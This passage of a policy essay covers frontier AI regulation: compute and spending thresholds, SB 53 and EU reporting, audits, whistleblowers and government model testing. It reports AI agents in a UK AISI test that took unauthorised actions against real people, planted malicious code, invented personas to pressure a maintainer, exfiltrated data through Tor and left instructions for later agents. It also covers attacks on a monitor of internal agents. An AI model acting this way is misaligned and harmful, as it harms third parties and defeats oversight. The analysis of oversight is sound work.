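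A developer can try to rebut that presumption with test results or forecasts, but it has to supply the evidence. The European Commission won't accept the argument that safeguards make a powerful model harmless, and the developer's duties continue while officials consider the case. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Union's *Annex XIII* (2024) lists what the Commission must consider, including the model's size, its training data and the computing power, cost or energy used to train it. After a designation, the developer must wait six months before asking for a reassessment.

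No one knows whether a capability-based rule covers a model until someone tests it. Ball and Ramakrishnan added that dangerous abilities may appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous. They also feared that developers would avoid looking for dangers if finding one brought new legal duties.

Requiring tests of every model above a compute threshold would weaken that incentive, since a developer couldn't avoid the duty by not looking for dangerous capabilities. Computing power is probably more useful for deciding which models to test than for deciding which are dangerous. ARI would start with the compute threshold and have the regulator adopt a capability definition once a workable one exists.

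Another weakness of the EU's version is that the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, so the standard rises as models improve. A model that could help someone attack a power grid might eventually fall below the standard while remaining just as dangerous.

### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offered the figure only as an illustration. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House science office.

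Some of the worst risks may not come from any single model. A foreign spy might steal an unpublished training method, or an employee might sabotage a company's safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart, for example if one is a skilled agent that knows little biology and the other is a weaker model that knows how to make a pathogen. A rule based on assessing each model separately could miss all of these risks.

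Covering companies also avoids having to decide when a changed model becomes a new one. Under the EU's rules, the Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large training run as the same model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, another company that modifies the model becomes responsible as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original computing power. For the example model above, that threshold would be 1.2 × 10^25 operations, yet a company can remove a model's safeguards with far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have each covered company report on all its models at regular intervals and before any major decision likely to increase risk.

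The company approach works particularly well for internal use. The EU's duties apply to models that a company places on the market. The Commission counts some internal use as placing on the market, such as use that is essential to a service for customers, but a developer that used a model only for its own research might argue that it was exempt. A rule triggered by the company's spending would apply to that developer from the start.

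One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan replied that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that there are so few firms at the frontier that this would be obvious. California's rule on affiliates works the same way.

A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend far less. Ball and Ramakrishnan conceded that their approach might then be inadequate by itself, and that they had no very good answer for models behind the frontier. They still thought the leading companies would pose distinctive risks and need separate attention. That is a persuasive reason to watch the leaders, but another rule would have to cover dangerous models that are cheap to develop. California's legislators accepted a similar gap when they wrote in SB 53 that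 smaller companies' models might need further legislation.

For the spending test, officials would have to decide which research counts as "advanced", and few people outside a company can see its spending plans. Still, annual spending includes much of what the $6 million figure for DeepSeek leaves out, and it probably changes more slowly than training methods do.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also described a compromise in which training one large model brings a company's wider activities under the law. California adopted roughly this design two months later in SB 53. Training a model with more than 10^26 operations triggers the law, but many of its duties concern how the company manages risk.

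### Who can change the line

The three laws differ in how easily anyone can correct a bad number.

| Law | Compute line | Revenue test | Who can change the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 (presumption) | None | The European Commission, for the compute line |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Over $500 million, for the heaviest duties | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Over $500 million, for the heaviest duties | The legislature |

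In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must favour definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify. These criteria suit revenue better than tested capability, which nobody can know before training. New York's new office can write rules to carry out the law and, from 2028, recommend amendments, but the statute sets the numbers.

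The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the compute threshold when technology makes that necessary. The threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, so the power to update it doesn't guarantee that officials will do so. The Commission also can't change the Act's basic focus on models rather than companies, and Winter and Bullock consider that focus a source of confusion.

Guidelines are even easier to revise. In its guidelines, the Commission set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for what normally counts as a general-purpose model, and it changed that figure after a public consultation. But guidelines don't bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

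Winter and Bullock prefer definitions that an agency can update, but they acknowledge that a fixed number has advantages. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition with no cost test. Legislators probably added the $100 million figure to assure start-ups that the bill would never apply to them, which they could not have done if an agency were free to lower the number. Agencies are also less accountable to voters than legislatures are, so Winter and Bullock would limit how much an agency may decide. A legislature could do this by letting the agency move a threshold only within a set range, so that small companies would know the lowest it could go.

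## Getting information from developers

Even when a law covers a developer, the developer knows far more about its models than officials do. Officials can learn from the documents it publishes, the confidential reports it sends them, outside auditors and its employees. The developer writes the documents and reports, and usually chooses the auditors. Employees can speak without its consent, but they may lose their jobs for doing so.

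The table lists the main written reports under the rules in California, New York and the EU, apart from incident reports.

| Report | Main content | Who receives it | When | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (California, New York) | How a large developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks | The public | Reviewed at least yearly | State officials, after publication |
| Transparency report (California, New York) | A new model's uses and restrictions; in California, large developers add summaries of risk assessments | The public | By the model's release | State officials, after publication |
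| Internal-use summary (California) | Catastrophic risks from the company's own use of its models | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule | No set procedure |
| Model report (EU code of practice) | Evidence about risks and reasons for releasing the model | EU AI Office | Around release, then usually every six months for leading models | EU AI Office |

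### Published frameworks and transparency reports

SB 53 was the first American state law aimed at potentially catastrophic AI risks, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), and it relies mostly on requiring developers to publish information. A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it decides whether a model could be dangerous, what it does about the danger and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

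The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. A developer can therefore leave fraud, discrimination and many smaller harms out of its framework.

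A large developer publishes a transparency report whenever it releases a new model. The report summarizes the developer's risk assessments and their results, and states how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers below the revenue threshold only have to publish basic facts, such as the model's intended uses.

SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes. But the company writes the framework itself, no state official has to approve it, and the law doesn't set a threshold for unacceptable danger. A vague framework is probably legally safer for the company than a precise one, because it contains fewer promises that the company could break. The attorney general can sue a company over a materially false statement, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

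Companies can also redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

New York's RAISE Act will require similar publications from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will send their safety reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services rather than to the attorney general, according to MultiState. The department already supervises banks and insurers continuously, so it may be better suited to monitoring than an office that mainly brings lawsuits. Its staff will need to learn how to read model tests, however.

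### What companies have filed under SB 53 so far

Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It is harder to tell which later documents exist because of the law. As the American law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out, a developer can comply by putting the required information in a system card, the long document about tests and safeguards that many companies already published with each model.

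California's SB 53 exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' reports from the state's public records law, so outsiders can't see them (full text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized annual report on incidents, and the attorney general must do the same for employees' reports. Neither report has to cover the internal-use summaries, so the public may never learn how many are filed or whether anyone reads them.

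### Confidential reports to a government

The EU relies more on reports that go directly to officials. Under its code of practice, a company that has signed the safety chapter sends the EU AI Office a report on each model the chapter covers by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can send a preliminary version by that deadline and the full report up to 15 business days later.

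In this report, the company has to explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. Those conditions give officials something specific to watch for after release. For example, if a company argues that a model is safe partly because it can't carry out a long cyberattack by itself, officials know which ability to test again when the company updates the model.

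The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless national security law requires them. The company only has to publish a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Confidentiality makes it easier for the company to include details that would help a competitor or a criminal, but outside researchers can't check the full report for mistakes. The company still chooses which evidence to emphasize. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

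The United States nearly had a confidential reporting system too. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on very large training runs and computing clusters, including any they planned for the next six months. Officials could then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no comparable right to ask questions about a summary.

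Training a model would have triggered the Commerce Department's rule even if a company kept the model for itself. The department never put the rule into force.

### Outside audits

An auditor can check whether a company's written claims are true, but legislators have hesitated to require audits. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits starting in 2030. The delay was meant to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature dropped the requirement, and the final law only requires developers to disclose how they use outside evaluators.

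Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

The value of an audit depends on what the auditor checks. The audits in the earlier version of SB 53 would have checked whether developers followed their own safety protocols. An auditor can do this fairly easily by comparing a company's records with its protocols, but a company with weak protocols could pass every year. Checking whether a model is dangerous, or whether the company's evidence supports its claims, requires more access and skill.

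Six companies have promised to hire auditors, though no law requires it. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The President's AI task force met the companies in December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Each company has until 31 December to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and to hire an outside auditor to do the same.

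The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026) and, according to Faisal, has no penalties for missed deadlines (*Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). Oddly, the companies will also choose their auditors before agreeing on control standards, because the deadlines for those standards and for board reviews fall in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

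A company that hires its own auditor can replace one that causes trouble. The same problem arises when listed companies have their accounts audited, and governments deal with it partly by setting standards for auditors and punishing those who ignore them. The accord does neither, and the government will learn about the auditors' findings only if the companies or the auditors pass them on.

### Why companies use their best models internally first

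Reporting matters most for models used only inside the company, since officials can't buy access to a model that has no customers. A developer has several reasons to use a new model itself before releasing it. Staff can start working with the model while safety tests and work on safeguards continue. Keeping it in-house also stops competitors from studying it or training their own models on its answers. If computing power is scarce, the company may earn more in the long run by using the model for research than by selling access.

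This last reason has become stronger as models have become more useful for AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems, which speeds up its work. In theory this could lead to "recursive self-improvement", where an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. The company said it had not reached that point.

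A model can cause harm through internal use, even if it is never released. An agent with access to a company's computers might damage them, get around the systems that monitor it or attack someone else's network. A flawed model might also introduce hidden faults into the model it helps to build. Over time, a company whose models speed up its research could develop AI far more advanced than officials and the public know about, since they mostly see released models.

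Outsiders can sometimes estimate how much AI increases what a company's researchers get done, using numbers the company chooses to publish. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at the independent evaluator METR, calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher could get done. He assumed that the quality and wordiness of the code hadn't changed, which outsiders can't easily check. Some of his METR colleagues disagreed with his conclusion.

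### How far the law reaches internal use

SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to explain how the company manages catastrophic risks from using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews risks before using a model extensively in-house. The company must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these risks, normally every three months.

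The duty has gaps. The developer can propose a different "reasonable" schedule, and the state gets a summary instead of the assessment itself. The law defines "deploy" as only making a model available to others, so a model that stays inside the company never needs a transparency report. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A company might not have to report that AI had doubled the speed of its research, because that would not in itself be a risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

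The law also allows officials to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but that clause doesn't mention the internal-use summaries. A state emergency office could therefore be the only public body that receives the summaries.

EU law covers internal use less directly. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. It also exempts a model used only for internal processes, unless those processes affect people's rights or are essential to a product or service for others.

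A company that intends to release a model has to notify the Commission soon after it knows that the model will exceed the compute threshold, which can be long before release. Under the code of practice, its later model report should describe how it has used the model, including for developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. The AI Office can therefore learn about months of internal use, but mostly afterwards. If the company never releases the model, the Office may not find out at all.

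### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR published the most detailed outside look at internal use so far, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), on 5 November. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, and by how much.

METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, doing about as much work as 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

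METR's access was unusually deep but not complete. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received direct access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa (2026) explained in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR did see those models' test scores and the dates when most employees had started using them. The dates showed when each advance had reached Anthropic's own research, even if Anthropic never released the model.

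Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

They based part of this estimate on AECI, a score that combines many tests. Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR got results from 1.1 to 2.9 when it made other reasonable choices in the analysis, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Either earlier scores had understated Anthropic's progress, or its models were less tuned to such tests than its competitors' models.

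METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it by October. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) stressed that this estimate was tentative and that other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Employees' impressions were much less useful. In informal polls, they said that the best internal model made them work about 12 times faster, but an experiment that takes less time to set up may still have to wait for a computer.

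If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress on such tasks in three months as it used to make in six. A quarterly report to California would then leave officials as far behind as a half-yearly report would have before, and an annual audit as far behind as one every two years.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the assessment, and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions covered key intermediate measures, estimates of how much Anthropic's training methods had improved, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which depended on evidence it couldn't show.

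The commercial reason for the redactions is plausible, and it is also a safety reason if a faster race between developers would be dangerous. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. Readers have to trust METR's judgment about the redacted evidence, which might matter most.

METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

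The public wording was defensible, because 1.97 is less than 2. But the uncertainty was far larger than that difference, so "about two" would have been more informative. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

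An outside reader of the public report could not have found this difference in wording. METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic also improved as METR gained more access. METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly designed staff survey. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report also relied substantially on non-public evidence, only some of which Anthropic had shared with METR.

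Even so, METR worked by invitation. Halfway through the eleven weeks, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable. METR disclosed that it could lose access to companies in future because it criticized redactions. One member of its team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR was open about these problems, but a less careful auditor might not have mentioned them.

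A public body with legal powers could solve part of this problem. It could read the unredacted evidence in confidence, and its future access wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill. It would need enough skilled staff, though. METR's team spent about 27 person-weeks on one question at one company, so a similar study at each of the accord's six signatories would take more than three person-years.

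Outside checks of internal use can be narrower. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI said it had patched those that affected the working system, but METR had not verified this. A government could ask for such a test before relying on a company's claim that it monitors its agents properly.

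### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a danger that their company has not reported. In June 2024 a group of current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight and only weak obligations to share what they knew about risks. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. A California Assembly analysis of SB 1047 later quoted the letter.

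SB 53 partly fills this gap. It bars developers from punishing covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists but doesn't have to show that the company broke a law. The law also protects employees who report violations of SB 53 itself. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An employee who wins a lawsuit can recover legal fees.

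But the law covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who discovered a problem by chance might have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal acts. The new law also excludes contractors, who may test models or work on security. It protects employees' reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not disclosures to journalists.

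SB 53's narrow definition of catastrophic risk also limits which employee reports it protects. Suppose an employee thinks the company has given the public a misleading account of how much AI is speeding up its research. SB 53 would protect a report about this only if the employee had reasonable cause to believe that the account broke the law or hid a catastrophic danger. An employee without a lawyer might find that hard to judge and say nothing. An employee who does come forward may see only part of what the company knows, so officials need to be able to check the claim.

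The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more subjects. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and members of both parties support it. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security vulnerabilities in AI systems, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety or national security. People who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then go to court, and companies couldn't make them sign these rights away. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

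## Testing models before and during a limited release

An official who doubts a developer's report can check part of it by testing the model. If only the developer and a few partners have the model, the developer has to agree to the test.

### The agreement with the developer

In the United States and Britain, developers sign up for testing voluntarily. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover testing before and after release, as well as joint research, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI had announced similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It has since renegotiated those to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.

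Specialists from other agencies can join CAISI's evaluations, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Testers can therefore use classified information that a developer's staff may lack, such as how foreign hackers work. But the developer may not learn exactly which tasks its model completed.

UK AISI has similar arrangements. According to its blog, it expanded its research agreement with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and announced one with Microsoft on the same day as CAISI.

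### What the developer hands over

Customers usually reach a frontier model through classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests or answers. UK AISI asks developers to switch off the filters that block hacking, because testers can't tell whether the model could have carried out a request that was blocked. Testers also need the public version, with the filters on, to find out how well the filters work.

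Testers may also give a model tools that a real attacker would have, such as internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 evaluation in which staff gave seven models internet access and ran a hacking challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents misused this access to take 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

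Security staff noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, and stopped every run within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm. But they caught the agent through general network monitoring, because nobody had built a system to monitor the test live. UK AISI admitted it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't reviewed that judgment quickly enough. Its testers must now justify internet access each time, and it is adding live monitoring.

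After the incident, developers have good reason to ask about a government's security before they hand over an unfiltered model, because a careless laboratory could cause the kind of harm it was set up to prevent.

### Choosing which dangers to test for

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers hacking, chemistry and biology, and "autonomy", which includes a model's ability to do AI research or copy itself onto other computers. The institute also studies persuasion and the strength of safeguards.

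Hacking is probably the easiest of these dangers to test, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. To find out whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, testers have to judge its advice or watch what people manage to do with it. A government might therefore learn most about the danger that is easiest to score, even if another is worse.

### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

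UK AISI tested the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The first part of the evaluation used "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. On the harder challenges, models had five attempts of up to 50 million tokens each. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

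These challenges test one skill at a time, while a real attacker has to combine many. The institute's staff therefore built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps to take full control of it, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each of the leading models had ten attempts and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

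The simulated network had no defenders and no security software, and the test didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gave it access, but couldn't tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

Mythos Preview also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulation involving industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the office part of the network, so the testers learned little about its skill with the equipment.

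Anthropic then gave the institute a newer version of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and completed Cooling Tower in three of ten. The institute concluded that a model can become noticeably more capable without getting a new name.

Cooling Tower is the stronger evidence for this, because no model had completed it before. The rise from three to six successes on The Last Ones could be luck. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six with about 26% to 88%. Whatever the cause, an official who relied on the first results would have underestimated the newer version.

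### A joint test of a Chinese model

Governments can test some models without any agreement. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and UK AISI published their first results on 23 July, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). This gave network defenders a few days' warning before anyone could download the model.

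The evaluators used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. A model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and gets credit for the stages it reaches. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice on the target, while the most capable models reached it for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

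Kimi K3 took over The Last Ones once in ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the evaluators could run, and they described the results as preliminary.

### What the developer does with the results

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said testers work directly with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. NIST expects CAISI's agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements". But neither institute can order a developer to change a model or postpone its release.

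Some findings are easier to act on than others. If testers find a request that gets past a filter, the developer can repair the filter and ask them to try again. If they find that a model is very good at hacking, the developer may have no simple repair, because the same skill makes the model good at programming and at fixing flaws. The developer can still strengthen the filters, watch users more closely or restrict the model to selected partners.

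Outsiders often can't tell which changes a developer made because of a government test. Even California, which requires large developers to disclose outside evaluators' involvement, doesn't require developers to list what they changed as a result.

Published results are also useful to others, including companies that know nothing about AI. After testing Mythos Preview, UK AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems and keep detailed logs.

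### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early government access.

The NSA's director uses these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of the federal cybersecurity agency. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) pointed out that this gives the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of a civilian body such as NIST. Officials can share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

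The NSA can't demand an unreleased model. Breaking Defense (2026) wrote that developers can't opt out of the NSA's oversight, but that is true only of models the NSA can obtain for itself, such as those already on sale.

A developer that wants to cooperate can ask officials whether a model still under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can offer up to 30 days of access before the limited release to "other trusted partners", so the public may have to wait much longer than 30 days. A developer that offered only two days of access would still be within the terms of the order.

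The government also helps choose the trusted partners. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Under another section of the order, officials must help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital that gets a model early can use it to find and repair weaknesses in its own systems before criminals have equally capable tools. Early access is also commercially valuable, so officials who help choose the partners influence which companies get ahead of their competitors.

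An earlier draft allowed the government 90 days, according to a post on the asapdba blog. Before that draft appeared in May, some officials had compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the US agency that approves medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* found that both the draft and the signed order contain the clause against mandatory licensing. But the clause covers only section 3, and officials keep their powers under other laws.

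### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the framework by the August deadline, Stanciuc reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026). On 4 August they told a handful of companies that they wouldn't publish it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the companies had commented on a draft but couldn't scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting, so they now work largely from memory. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026).

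Most of the public information comes from people who attended the meeting or heard about it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) describes a framework for closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said nobody had clearly defined either term. Officials from several agencies carry out the review. They want models as close as possible to launch, and they keep them in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The developer's employees would have limited access during the review.

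Testing a nearly finished model gives officials more accurate results, since the model won't change much afterwards. But the developer may already have used it internally for months, and has little time to fix what the testers find. The limit on employee access would reduce internal use during the review. It would also make participation more burdensome, especially for a company that relies on its newest model for its own research. Such a company might offer a shorter review or none.

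Companies that weren't at the meeting have another reason to stay out, because they don't know what they would be agreeing to. Open-weight models are exempt for now, although officials told the industry they were considering including them, according to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*. The exemption covers the leading Chinese models. CAISI can still test them after release, as it did with Kimi K3, but then officials and criminals may get the model on the same day.

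### Washington and London disagree over who tests first

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the American government had tested them. Politico revealed the request, which Stan (2026) described in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. An American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that it treated every new frontier model this way "because they're American companies". Earlier that year, the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

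Anthropic appears to have complied. It didn't give UK AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, which only a group of American organisations could use at first. Anthropic said it was working with the government to expand access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

The request lasted only a few weeks. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed it, so American developers could again share models with the British before release. The White House and the two companies hadn't responded to requests for comment when the Straits Times covered the news in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

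Testing in the United States first makes some sense, because a model that is very good at hacking could find weaknesses in American government systems. But giving the model to an allied laboratory at the same time adds little to that risk if the laboratory is secure, and two teams with different tests are likely to find more than one team would. Britain's access to an American model depends on the developer's goodwill and, as became clear in September, on the American government.

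### What a clean test result can prove

Suppose that testers try to make a model do something dangerous and it never does. They still can't conclude that it never will. If the model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is:

(1 − p)^n

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this chance at 5% and solve for *p*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. This gives −np ≈ −3, or:

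p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, the upper limit at 95% confidence. The table shows how many failures a day that rate would allow if people used the model a billion times a day.

| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at that rate, in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
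| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |

If a system is used a billion times a day, a failure that happens once in a million uses would occur about 1,000 times a day, but 3,000 trials would have only a 0.3% chance of revealing it. Testers can run millions of short questions automatically, but they can't run millions of long tasks. For example, 3,000 attempts at The Last Ones would use 300 billion tokens if each attempt used its full 100 million.

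Kimi K3 did not reach the most serious stage on any of 41 flaws. By the same formula, its true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as about 7%. Even that estimate assumes the 41 flaws are a fair sample of those an attacker might try, but all of them come from one piece of software.

Repeated runs may not be independent either, and the formula doesn't strictly apply when they aren't. In the July incident, one of UK AISI's agents left public messages and instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

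Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in a small test. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised action in one of its 35 runs in that evaluation. If that was its true rate, a ten-run test would have had about a 75% chance of missing this behaviour.

These limits matter less when testers want to know whether a model can do something at all, because a single success shows that it can. An attacker who can try many times also needs only one success. The formula matters most for safety claims, such as the claim that a model almost never helps with a weapon or never acts against its instructions.

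### When testers misjudge a model's ability

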